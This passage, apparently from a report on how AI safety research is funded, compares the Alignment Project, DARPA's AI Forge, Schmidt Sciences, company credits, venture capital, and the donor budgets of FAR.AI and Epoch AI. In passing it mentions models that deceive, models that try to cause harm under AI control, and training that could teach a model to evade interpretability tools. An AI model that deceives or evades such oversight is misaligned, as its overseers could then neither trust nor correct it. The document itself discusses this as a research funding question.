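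UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate was at most 7.5%, lower than any in the table above, but most of the unsuccessful applicants had written only 1,200 words. If the first stage took three days and the full proposal another fifteen, the 800 applicants would have spent 2,400 days on the first stage and the 101 shortlisted ones 1,515 days on the second, or about 65 days per grant. If all 800 had also written full proposals, the total would have been 240 days per grant.

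The funded projects also look much closer to the field's concerns than NSF's did. One recipient, the nonprofit LawZero, is building an AI system meant to judge the reliability of information without pursuing goals of its own. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford group wants to make the results of AI training more predictable. Several of these researchers are established academics from other fields, as supporters of NSF funding had hoped. The projects probably fit better because alignment specialists wrote the research priorities and reviewed the first-stage applications.

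UK AISI pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). A nonprofit that spreads a £300,000 grant evenly over a year spends £25,000 a month. If each payment arrives a month after the month it covers, the nonprofit needs about £50,000 of its own in the meantime. A university can easily afford this, but a new nonprofit may need general support from a philanthropic funder first.

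The terms are also tighter than those of a typical philanthropic grant:

- The money cannot pay for lobbying, staff training or equipment meant to outlast the project.
- Overheads count only if they support the project directly.
- The recipient owns any intellectual property but must license it to the Alignment Project without charge.
- If the work is not finished, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.
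- The recipient must submit a final report, which the institute checks against the agreed outcomes.

The programme was also less independent of the AI industry than its government origin suggests. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts its total funding at £27 million, of which £5.6 million, or 21%, came from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders also contributed.

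In February 2026, UK AISI promised a second round of grants that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later stated that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants. An organisation can count on a grant it has already won, but it would be unwise to plan next year's salaries around a government programme that has run only once.

The Alignment Project pool was also small compared with what Coefficient can give. It funded 60 projects at an average of £450,000. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, founded by the institute's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, is more than four times the whole pool. Public money on this scale can support a team or add to a larger budget, but it could not replace Coefficient's funding for an organisation like Resolution.

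Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put more money, £59 million, into its Safeguarded AI programme. But it backs only one approach, using mathematical proofs to guarantee that AI systems behave safely, so it suits far fewer applicants.

### AI Forge and national security

In 2026 NSF joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, in a programme for university research. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists three subjects: interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) and AI control (preventing harm even from a model that tries to cause it). These subjects match the field's own priorities much better than NSF's earlier awards did.

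Only university-led teams could apply, so an independent nonprofit would have needed a university partner to lead its application. Before the call, DARPA had asked specifically about the interests of US universities. Awards ranged from $750,000 to $3 million, and the deadline was 24 August, according to Granted AI, a company that lists grants. Projects last one year, which is enough to pay a postdoctoral researcher and some students but makes it hard to hire experienced people away from permanent jobs.

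The programme's purpose is national security, and DARPA expects the research to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Someone who thinks governments are already adopting AI too quickly might turn the money down, even for a project they would gladly do for another funder. Others will see little conflict, because a reliable way to detect deception in a model is useful whoever pays for it.

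Safety researchers might achieve more by answering a request for information or attending a workshop than by submitting an early proposal to AI Forge. DARPA (2026) drew AI Forge's research challenges partly from a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, months before any university could apply. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so safety researchers may get further chances to influence them.

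Applicants in Europe face more paperwork, and the large totals can mislead because they cover more than trustworthy AI. EEAS's *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI* describes calls worth €307.3 million under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Of this, €221.8 million is shared between trustworthy AI, robotics, quantum technologies and virtual worlds. Applicants must form a consortium of at least three organisations from three countries, according to Granted AI's *EU Pours EUR 307M Into AI Research*. Under the previous EU programme, applicants spent 27 days on a single-stage proposal and 43 on one with several stages.

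Canada has offered a simpler but much smaller set of grants. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reports ten one-year grants of $100,000 each.

### What a university gives and takes

Many of these programmes are easiest to enter with a university post, and some are closed to people without one. The Alignment Project accepted nonprofits and companies, but the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation that lasted the whole grant, which ruled out most PhD students. Independent researchers could apply if the institute found them a host. Universities also have grants offices and students who can work on the project.

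In exchange, researchers give up some control over their time and money. Von Hippel and von Hippel estimate that 116 hours takes up at least eight weeks of a typical teaching professor's research time. Some applicants in the study by Pollitt and colleagues blamed their own university's rules for much of the burden. Changing university also ends an Alignment Project grantee's funding agreement.

The university also keeps part of a grant for indirect costs, which are shared expenses such as buildings and administration. In the United States, each university negotiates a rate with the federal government and charges it on most of a project's direct costs. If the rate is 55% and applies to all direct costs, a $1 million award leaves about $645,000 for the research itself. In May 2025, NSF tried to cap the rate at 15%, which would have left about $870,000, but universities would have had to find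 other money for the laboratories and support staff that researchers use. A federal court struck down the cap a month later. Organisations without a negotiated rate, including many young nonprofits, can charge up to 15%.

Federal money also carries political risk. The White House proposed cutting NSF's budget for 2026 from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress approved $8.75 billion in January. Individual subjects can still lose funding when the total is stable. NSF cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025, including grants on disinformation, a topic Dori-Hacohen had cited in 2022 as proof that researchers could win NSF over.

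## Foundations, companies and venture capital

A private foundation does not have to wait for a legislature or follow federal rules on overheads. But only two of the thirteen AI safety funders on Manifund's list are clearly outside effective altruism. They are the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in an AI company, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy, founded in 2024.

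### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences announced its first AI safety grants in February 2025, giving $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The organisation explained in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute to the field. Besides money, it offered them computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

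The 2026 call offered much larger awards for one to three years, with up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another. Schmidt Sciences wanted research on why training leaves models with unintended goals, how to change what models learn as well as what they say, and how to oversee systems more capable than their overseers. These subjects are much closer to the field's concerns than NSF's robots and self-driving cars were. Applicants who proposed a new benchmark had to argue that it would measure what it was supposed to.

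Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply, while companies could only join as partners. A new nonprofit could apply before it had charitable status, as long as it had that status by the final stage of selection. The money could pay for staff, students, equipment and computing. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) excluded research that advocates specific policies or legislation, so much AI governance work needs other funders.

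Schmidt Sciences usually funds projects through gifts, which require a short letter instead of the signed contract a grant would need. It pays for one year at a time and decides whether to fund the next after reading a report on progress and spending. A team with a three-year, $3 million project may therefore have only $1 million assured when it starts hiring. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance if a university's rules or local law require it, as French law does for some postdoctoral posts.

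The limit on indirect costs can be a bigger problem. Indirect costs can make up at most 10% of a Schmidt award, so a $1 million award covers $900,000 of research and $100,000 of overheads. A university that normally charges 55% would charge $495,000 in overheads on that $900,000, so it has to find or waive the remaining $395,000. A nonprofit whose rent, accounting and management add 25% to its research costs would be $125,000 short. General support from another funder can fill the gap, but that funder may well be Coefficient, so winning a Schmidt award can increase a group's need for Coefficient's money.

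Timing is a further difficulty, because Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* rule out unsolicited proposals. According to Manifund, all three of Schmidt Sciences' 2026 calls on AI safety had closed by August, and by 1 November the organisation had announced no recipients, although decisions on two of the calls were due in the summer. The programme's leader left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Schmidt Sciences' advisory board on AI safety also includes some people familiar to the field's usual applicants, among them JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Open Philanthropy.

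### Foundations with other priorities

Ten older American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, promised $500 million for AI over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, about five times what Manifund estimates Schmidt Sciences will spend on AI safety in 2026.

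Most of this money seems to go to problems other than AI safety. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* reports that nine organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital rights. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) invited nonprofits in the United States to apply for $10 million in funding for work on education, labour, and the arts and humanities.

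Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) required projects to be "community-led", meaning that the people most affected by the technology set the goals and drive the work. A teachers' union could qualify with a project on AI tutors, but a laboratory that has already decided to study deception in language models would struggle to. The coalition also gives priority to projects that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, though some safety researchers consider releasing such models dangerous in itself. The call is a poor fit for most technical groups. It might suit a governance group with real ties to workers or schools, and the wider initiative also covers democracy and security.

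In 2024 Angie Normandale, a lawyer and fundraiser, looked for outside funding for PIBBSS, a research programme that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. She then proposed to do the same for the whole field. Her Manifund proposal, *Seeding a business which finds grants and High Net Worth Individuals*, describes a searchable database of grants, help with writing applications, and later a circle of wealthy donors. She asked for $5,000 to finish the database and up to $120,000 for a year of meeting donors in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Epoch AI and BlueDot were among the groups that expressed interest.

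Normandale found that outside funders judge applications differently from EA-linked ones. An EA-linked funder may be more interested in a problem because few people work on it, but she warned that others may see that as a sign that the problem is unimportant. Outside funders also want detailed budgets with proof of past spending, and evidence that a project involves the public or a diverse group of people. She suggested looking for grants from funders whose interests already overlap with a group's work, such as women-in-technology grants for Athena, a mentoring programme for women in alignment research, or arts and journalism grants for public campaigns.

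Commercial fundraisers were a poor substitute. The consultants she met struggled to understand what AI safety groups do, and charged up to $6,000 a month or up to 15% of the money raised. At the top rates, the monthly fee is lower than the commission only if the consultant raises more than $480,000 a year.

The project probably achieved little. About two years after Normandale posted it, its page listed no grants won, and the database was still 70% complete, the same figure as in an earlier version, Manifund's *Diversify funding for AI safety*. Some of the interested groups may have received unrecorded help. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had asked at the start whether Normandale had a broad enough network of funders and could explain AI safety to them. The lack of results doesn't answer his question, and it is little evidence of whether a better-funded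 attempt would work.

A donor who announces a budget for AI safety may not spend it. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it was giving the field $20 million a year. In early 2025, people looking for new donors cited the fund as a hopeful sign. According to Manifund, the money seems not to have arrived, and the fund has since removed the figure from its website.

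### Company grants and computing credits

The OpenAI Foundation could soon give far more to AI safety than any foundation outside EA has so far. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The recipients were still unknown in November, but the Foundation was hiring a programme officer for model safety, so model safety groups may be able to speak to someone there before they can apply.

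The Foundation has disclosed much more about a different programme. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American nonprofits that share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, for community services, the arts and local journalism. Recipients may spend the money as they like and do not have to use OpenAI's products. If the resilience grants come on the same terms, they would be more flexible than almost any other outside money in the field.

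Several AI companies have also funded safety work jointly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropic partners and more than $10 million. In December 2025, the fund announced its latest grants, which totalled at least $5 million and went to 11 organisations. These included SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit), two universities and a private firm, so applicants did not need charitable status. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions more than 100 proposals, so about one in ten succeeded.

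The fund now appears to be winding down and has announced no grants in 2026. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first, but Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. This removed a layer of separation between the grantees and the companies whose products many of them test.

Other companies pay partly or wholly in computing:

- Thinking Machines, an AI developer, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites research on open-weight models, including safeguards that survive later retraining.
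- The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing that it values at $250 million over five years to research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents.
- Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has set aside $5 million for researchers' time, conference costs, access to models and the time of its own experts. It accepts applicants only from the United States and the UK, and excludes startups that sell AI training data, as Mercor does.

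Credits are worth their full price only to a group that would have bought the same service anyway. If a laboratory planned to spend $20,000 on retraining models and receives $50,000 in credits, it saves $20,000 in cash and gets $30,000 of extra computing that it may not need. It cannot pay a researcher with the credits if its main funder leaves. Credits also encourage the laboratory to build its experiments around one supplier's tools. A cash grant for computing, like the $600,000 that Coefficient gave Epoch AI in July 2026, lets the recipient choose the supplier.

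### When a group judges its donor

Payment from a company, like gifts from its shareholders, can make an evaluator reluctant to publish bad results. This can happen without any threat, because the evaluator knows that the next contract or grant is optional. The funding can also lead readers to distrust good results, even accurate ones.

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not publicly disclose OpenAI's support until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its own model's results on the test. Epoch later accepted that it should have pushed harder for permission to disclose this support to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. The late disclosure gave outsiders a reason to doubt the results, though it was not evidence that anyone had falsified them.

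Epoch still works for AI companies, and its published client list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with British and European government bodies. Epoch AI's *Funders* describes the questions Epoch asks before accepting a project, including whether it will have full editorial control and can publish the work. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants, so that donors do not subsidise its clients, and promises to disclose sponsorship and agreements over access to data. These rules protect what Epoch publishes about a project more than they protect its choice of projects, because a company can decline to commission research that it expects to be embarrassing.

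Astralis Foundation refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, as well as from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. Such a policy is easier for a grantmaker than for a group that tests models. METR has avoided taking payment for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator that refused those too would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

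Pooled funds offer some protection, because a donor cannot easily punish one recipient. For example, AI companies help pay for UK AISI's Alignment Project, but the institute runs the selection. A group is also safer when a company supplies only a small share of its budget. If the company provides $100,000 of a $2 million budget, the group can lose that money without laying off many people. If it provides $1 million and withdraws it over an honest report, half the staff could lose their jobs.

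### What investors need in return

Only organisations that can sell shares can raise venture capital, so a nonprofit would have to start a company or become one. The company can spend the money on salaries, computing, sales or almost anything else that helps it grow, and it doesn't have to meet milestones as it would with a government grant. In exchange, investors get part of the company and often a seat on its board, and they need it to become valuable enough for someone to buy their shares.

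For example, a fund might pay $5 million for 20% of a company, which values the company at $25 million. Later investors then buy newly issued shares, and the first fund's stake falls to 12%. Many of the fund's other companies will fail, so it hopes to make perhaps ten times its money on this one, or $50 million. A 12% stake is worth that much only if the company is worth about $417 million. If buyers pay ten times annual revenue, the company needs sales of nearly $42 million a year.

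Few kinds of safety research could bring in that much. Companies will pay for tools that stop their AI systems from leaking data or offending customers, but a proof that some alignment method fails is harder to sell. So the pressure to change the research agenda can begin before an investor asks for anything.

Conjecture, a London company that started in 2022 with backing from technology investors, first researched interpretability and the theory of language models. In early 2023 its founders made "cognitive emulation", building AI systems out of parts whose reasoning people can follow, the main project. They gave safety reasons for the change, and might well have made it without investors. But a working system is easier to sell than a theory of language models, so the research and commercial motives are hard to separate.

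Goodfire has stayed closer to its original subject, interpretability. It raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round that included Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Even to triple their money, investors who bought at that valuation need the company to be worth $3.75 billion, and more if later rounds dilute their shares. Goodfire now also uses interpretability to guide model training and to extract findings from scientific models, both of which could have large markets. Some safety researchers worry that training a model with these tools could teach it to evade them.

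Apollo Research, by comparison, grew on grants, including some from the German investor Jan Beckers's foundation. It began in 2023 with work on both interpretability and deceptive behaviour in models, then concentrated on deception. Its co-founder Lee Sharkey and other interpretability researchers moved to Goodfire, a venture-backed company where they could pursue their subject. An agenda can therefore narrow without venture capital. Three organisations are too few to show how often investors cause such changes, but they suggest that a founder should worry most about research with no plausible customer.

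An organisation can also earn money without investors. Abramovitch recommended this for EA organisations in general, because the income comes from a new source and tests whether anyone wants the product. He had seen people spend a long time on research or software without first asking the intended users, who then hardly used it. But he pointed out that animals, the very poor and future generations cannot pay for the work that helps them. A group that needs customers may also build the version that sells best rather than the one that does the most good.

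Both points apply to AI safety. A bank that buys a monitoring tool gives the tool's developer useful evidence about what works in practice. But the bank will pay for protection against its own losses, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are not its customers. An organisation that sells services without outside investors can at least stay small, since nobody needs it to reach $417 million.

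Coefficient Giving has also begun to invest in companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, the shares would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, and not to Coefficient or Good Ventures. According to Manifund, Coefficient wants to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in companies the policy would affect. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is unknown.

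Under this arrangement, Coefficient does not profit if a company it backed wins a government contract or escapes a regulation. The company still faces commercial pressure, because its other investors want a return. It also still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna, because Coefficient's investments come from the same fortune as its grants. A founder who wants money from a different source could turn to another investor, such as Halcyon Futures, which invests up to $5 million in new safety and security companies, and sometimes much more.

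### The budgets of FAR.AI and Epoch AI

FAR.AI seems to have diversified its funding successfully. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its principal supporters as Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. FAR.AI expects this mix to protect its independence and help it survive changes in funding.

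The announcement does not give the amount from each funder, but their average grants allow a rough estimate. The average was about $370,000 in Schmidt Sciences' first round, $390,000 in SFF's 2025 round and $455,000 in the AI Safety Fund's last round. If FAR.AI received one average grant from each, the three would have supplied $1.2 million, or 4% of the $30 million. Even grants five times that size would have supplied only 20%. The rest would have come from Coefficient, CSET or donors that FAR.AI did not name. CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

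Coefficient therefore probably supplied most of the money. FAR.AI also passes some of Coefficient's money on to academics and independent researchers through its own grant programme, which is funded by a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to *Grantmaking*. The other four funders may still be valuable because each has examined FAR.AI and could give more in an emergency, but their usual grants are far too small to replace Coefficient's.

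With Epoch AI there is less need to guess, because it publishes the date and size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. The totals since 2022 are:

| Donor | Listed donations ($M) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 47.85 | 96% |
| Jaan Tallinn and SFF | 1.25 | 2% |
| Five others with published amounts | 0.97 | 2% |
| **Total** | **50.06** | **100%** |

The list also includes Schmidt Sciences, without an amount. The largest entry is $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, a third of its three-year, $68 million commitment. Coefficient's share was already about 93% before that month.

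Income from clients would lower these percentages, but probably not by much. Epoch lists 17 projects and consultations without their prices, and its threshold for listing one is about $30,000. Coefficient's share would fall to half only if those 17 had brought in about $45.6 million, an average of $2.7 million each.

Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a wider portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. But if AI shares crashed, Epoch's savings and its donors' fortunes would lose value at the same time.
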